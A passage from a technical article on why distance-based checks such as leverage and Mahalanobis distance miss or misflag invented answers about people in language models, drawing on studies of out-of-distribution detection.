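Leverage uses only the subject vectors, so if the reference samples for father and native language contain the same people, Ha Songmin gets the same score for both. This also holds for Mahalanobis distance, the hull test, and ridge leverage with a fixed λ.

The model may still treat the two questions very differently. In SyntHal, models invented answers more often for more linear relations, and in measurements on OLMo-3-7B, the native-language relation was far more linear than the father relation. We therefore expect models to invent languages more often than fathers, but SyntHal has no native-language questions to test this.

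Multiplying 1 + h by σ_r², the residual variance of each relation's map, gives the variance of the prediction error, which depends on the relation as well as the leverage h. The table shows the effect with made-up values.

| Question | Leverage | Residual variance | Variance of the prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known person's native language | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Invented person's native language | 2 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
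| Known person's father | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Invented person's father | 2 | 0.6 | 1.80 |

σ_r² multiplies every score within a relation by the same number, so the ranking and AUROC within that relation don't change. But it worsens the ranking across relations, where the invented person's native language now looks safer than the known person's father. Relations that fit better get narrower intervals, but the SyntHal results suggest that invented answers are more common in those relations.

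This is a derivation, not an experimental result. It assumes that more linear relations have smaller residual variances. That is plausible but not certain, because Lu and colleagues measure linearity by direction rather than by squared error. With fewer people than dimensions, the minimum-norm map fits its reference sample exactly, so σ_r² would have to be estimated from held-out people.

The adjustment could still help with real people, because models are more often right about them on linear relations. But the interval describes the error in predicting an object vector that exists, and an invented person has no native language to predict. Lu and colleagues suggest stricter evidence checks for highly linear relations, whereas the narrower intervals would encourage looser ones. A stricter leverage check could use a lower threshold for those relations, but choosing that threshold would require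 examples of invented people.

In experiments with image and text classifiers, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026, *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*) froze pretrained networks and repeatedly trained new linear classifiers on the same vectors. For each example, they searched nearby for a vector that would change the predicted class. The success rate varied substantially between classifiers, although their accuracy hardly changed. Any check that uses only the vectors would give all these classifiers identical scores. Distance to the decision boundary predicted whether the search would succeed much better than accuracy did, and adding the distance to examples of the other class improved the prediction further. This suggests combining distance from the data with information about how the model behaves at the point being checked.

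### Errors in the middle of the data

Distance checks can miss errors about familiar people, because a model can have learned a lot about a person but not the requested fact. Yehudi Menuhin was a famous violinist, so his vector may well lie among those of other musicians, yet one model gave a made-up name for his father. Leverage would depend on the position of Menuhin's vector, not on whether the model had learned who his father was. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of the Polish language model Bielik, similarly distinguishes familiarity with an entity from reliability about facts. It compares famous entities with obscure real ones and plausible invented ones.

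Errors can also occur in gaps between reference points. Suppose 50 reference people have a value of 0 in some direction and 50 have a value of 10, and the true relation is

o = s(10 − s)/5

The true output is 0 for every reference person, so the fitted line predicts 0 everywhere, but the correct value at s = 5 is 5. Leverage at that point is 0.01, the lowest possible value, compared with 0.02 for each reference person. The point is also inside the convex hull. Calibration on held-out people from the same two groups wouldn't reveal the problem, because the map would predict all of them perfectly.

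Nearest-neighbour distance would detect this gap, but it can't help when a relation changes over a short distance or differs between kinds of subject. Lu and colleagues found that the fit varied widely between subjects for company headquarters, mothers and fathers, as well as for products and their makers. They didn't test whether the badly fitted subjects were also the most distant.

### Unfamiliar inputs that move towards the centre

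Distance checks rely on unfamiliar inputs landing farther out than familiar ones, so they can miss unfamiliar inputs that land closer in. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave image classifiers increasingly distorted digits and photographs and measured the length of the vectors at each layer. In the later layers, the vectors became shorter as the distortion increased.

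Kang and colleagues propose that a layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and that training examples lie mostly in those directions. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside them, so the layer passes on less of its signal. The signal weakens further over several layers until the network's constant terms largely determine the output. They found that these terms produce an output close to the best single answer for the whole training set, which for a classifier is the list of class frequencies.

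In the example with six reference points, whose mean is at zero, the new point (1.5, −1.5) has a leverage of 4.67 and a squared Mahalanobis distance of 22.5. If a network shrank this vector to a third of its length, it would become (0.5, −0.5), which is one of the reference points and has a leverage of 0.667. The squared distance falls with the square of the length, so it would drop to 2.5.

If the reference vectors are all far from zero and vary little in length, a vector that shrinks towards zero becomes more unusual rather than less.

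When vector lengths vary a lot, as in SwinV2-B, a distance check can mistake short OOD vectors for familiar ones. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. However, they found that OOD vectors are not shorter in every network, and they note that earlier evidence for this pattern came mostly from simple networks with very long training. So we can't simply replace the distance check with a rule that flags short vectors.

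Unfamiliar text can change a language model's vectors in other ways. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that the last hidden states become sparser, with a few entries making up more of the vector's total size. Sparsity is different from length, since (2, 0, 0, 0) is sparser than (1, 1, 1, 1) but equally long. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) adapts a score that depends partly on how far the input's token vectors spread around their own mean. The original method treats a wide spread as a sign of a faithful answer, so the adapted detector takes a narrow spread as a warning.

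One remedy is to flag vectors that are unusually close to the mean as well as those unusually far from it. In the previous section's example of normally distributed vectors with 4,096 entries, moving a typical vector 10% closer to the mean reduces its squared distance from 4,096 to about 3,318, a drop of more than eight standard deviations. A lower threshold would easily flag this vector, which an upper threshold alone would accept. Real vectors vary more in length than this model implies, so the difference would be less clear. Li and colleagues also object that typicality depends on the property we choose to measure. For example, a vector of zeros has a very unusual length for such a distribution, but the average of its entries is ordinary.

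Shrinking also affects the answer, and might help explain why a model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. However, Kang and colleagues tested classifiers and regression networks, and did not test models that write answers. Only one of their networks handled language, and it classified Amazon reviews. They also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

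Training can make the default answer safer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each choice, with 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class averages −3.5 points, so abstaining is the best constant choice. As the images became less familiar, these networks abstained more often, while ordinary classifiers, which had no reason to learn to abstain, almost never did.

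### Far away and still right

Some distant points are harmless because the unusual part of the vector doesn't affect the answer. In the earlier three-variable example, ignoring the third direction made the prediction at (1, 0, 5) wrong by 10 when the true coefficient was 2. If the coefficient is zero, ignoring that direction causes no error, but the ridge leverage is just as high.

Networks often learn to ignore such differences, as their designers intend. Li and colleagues cite noisy photographs, medical images from another hospital, and typed digits given to a model trained on handwritten ones. A detector may correctly identify these inputs as coming from a different distribution, but rejecting them all would discard answers that the model could get right. Li and colleagues argue that developers need to decide whether a model should handle a given change or flag it.

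Training a model to flag unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. Li and colleagues used a method called outlier exposure, which trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated images. The method improved detection of most new kinds of object, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on changed images of the original classes, such as noisy or blurred ones.

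False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. Müller and Hein set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images and counted how many of the 1,000 classes had at least one rejected image. The count was 634 for standard Mahalanobis distance and 728 for Mahalanobis++. With about 50 test images per class, rejecting 5% of images at random would affect about 920 classes, so both detectors concentrated their false alarms in certain classes. A check on names that flagged only 5% of known people overall might likewise flag a much larger share of those whose names or backgrounds are rare in the reference sample. These false alarms would add to those caused by having too few reference people.
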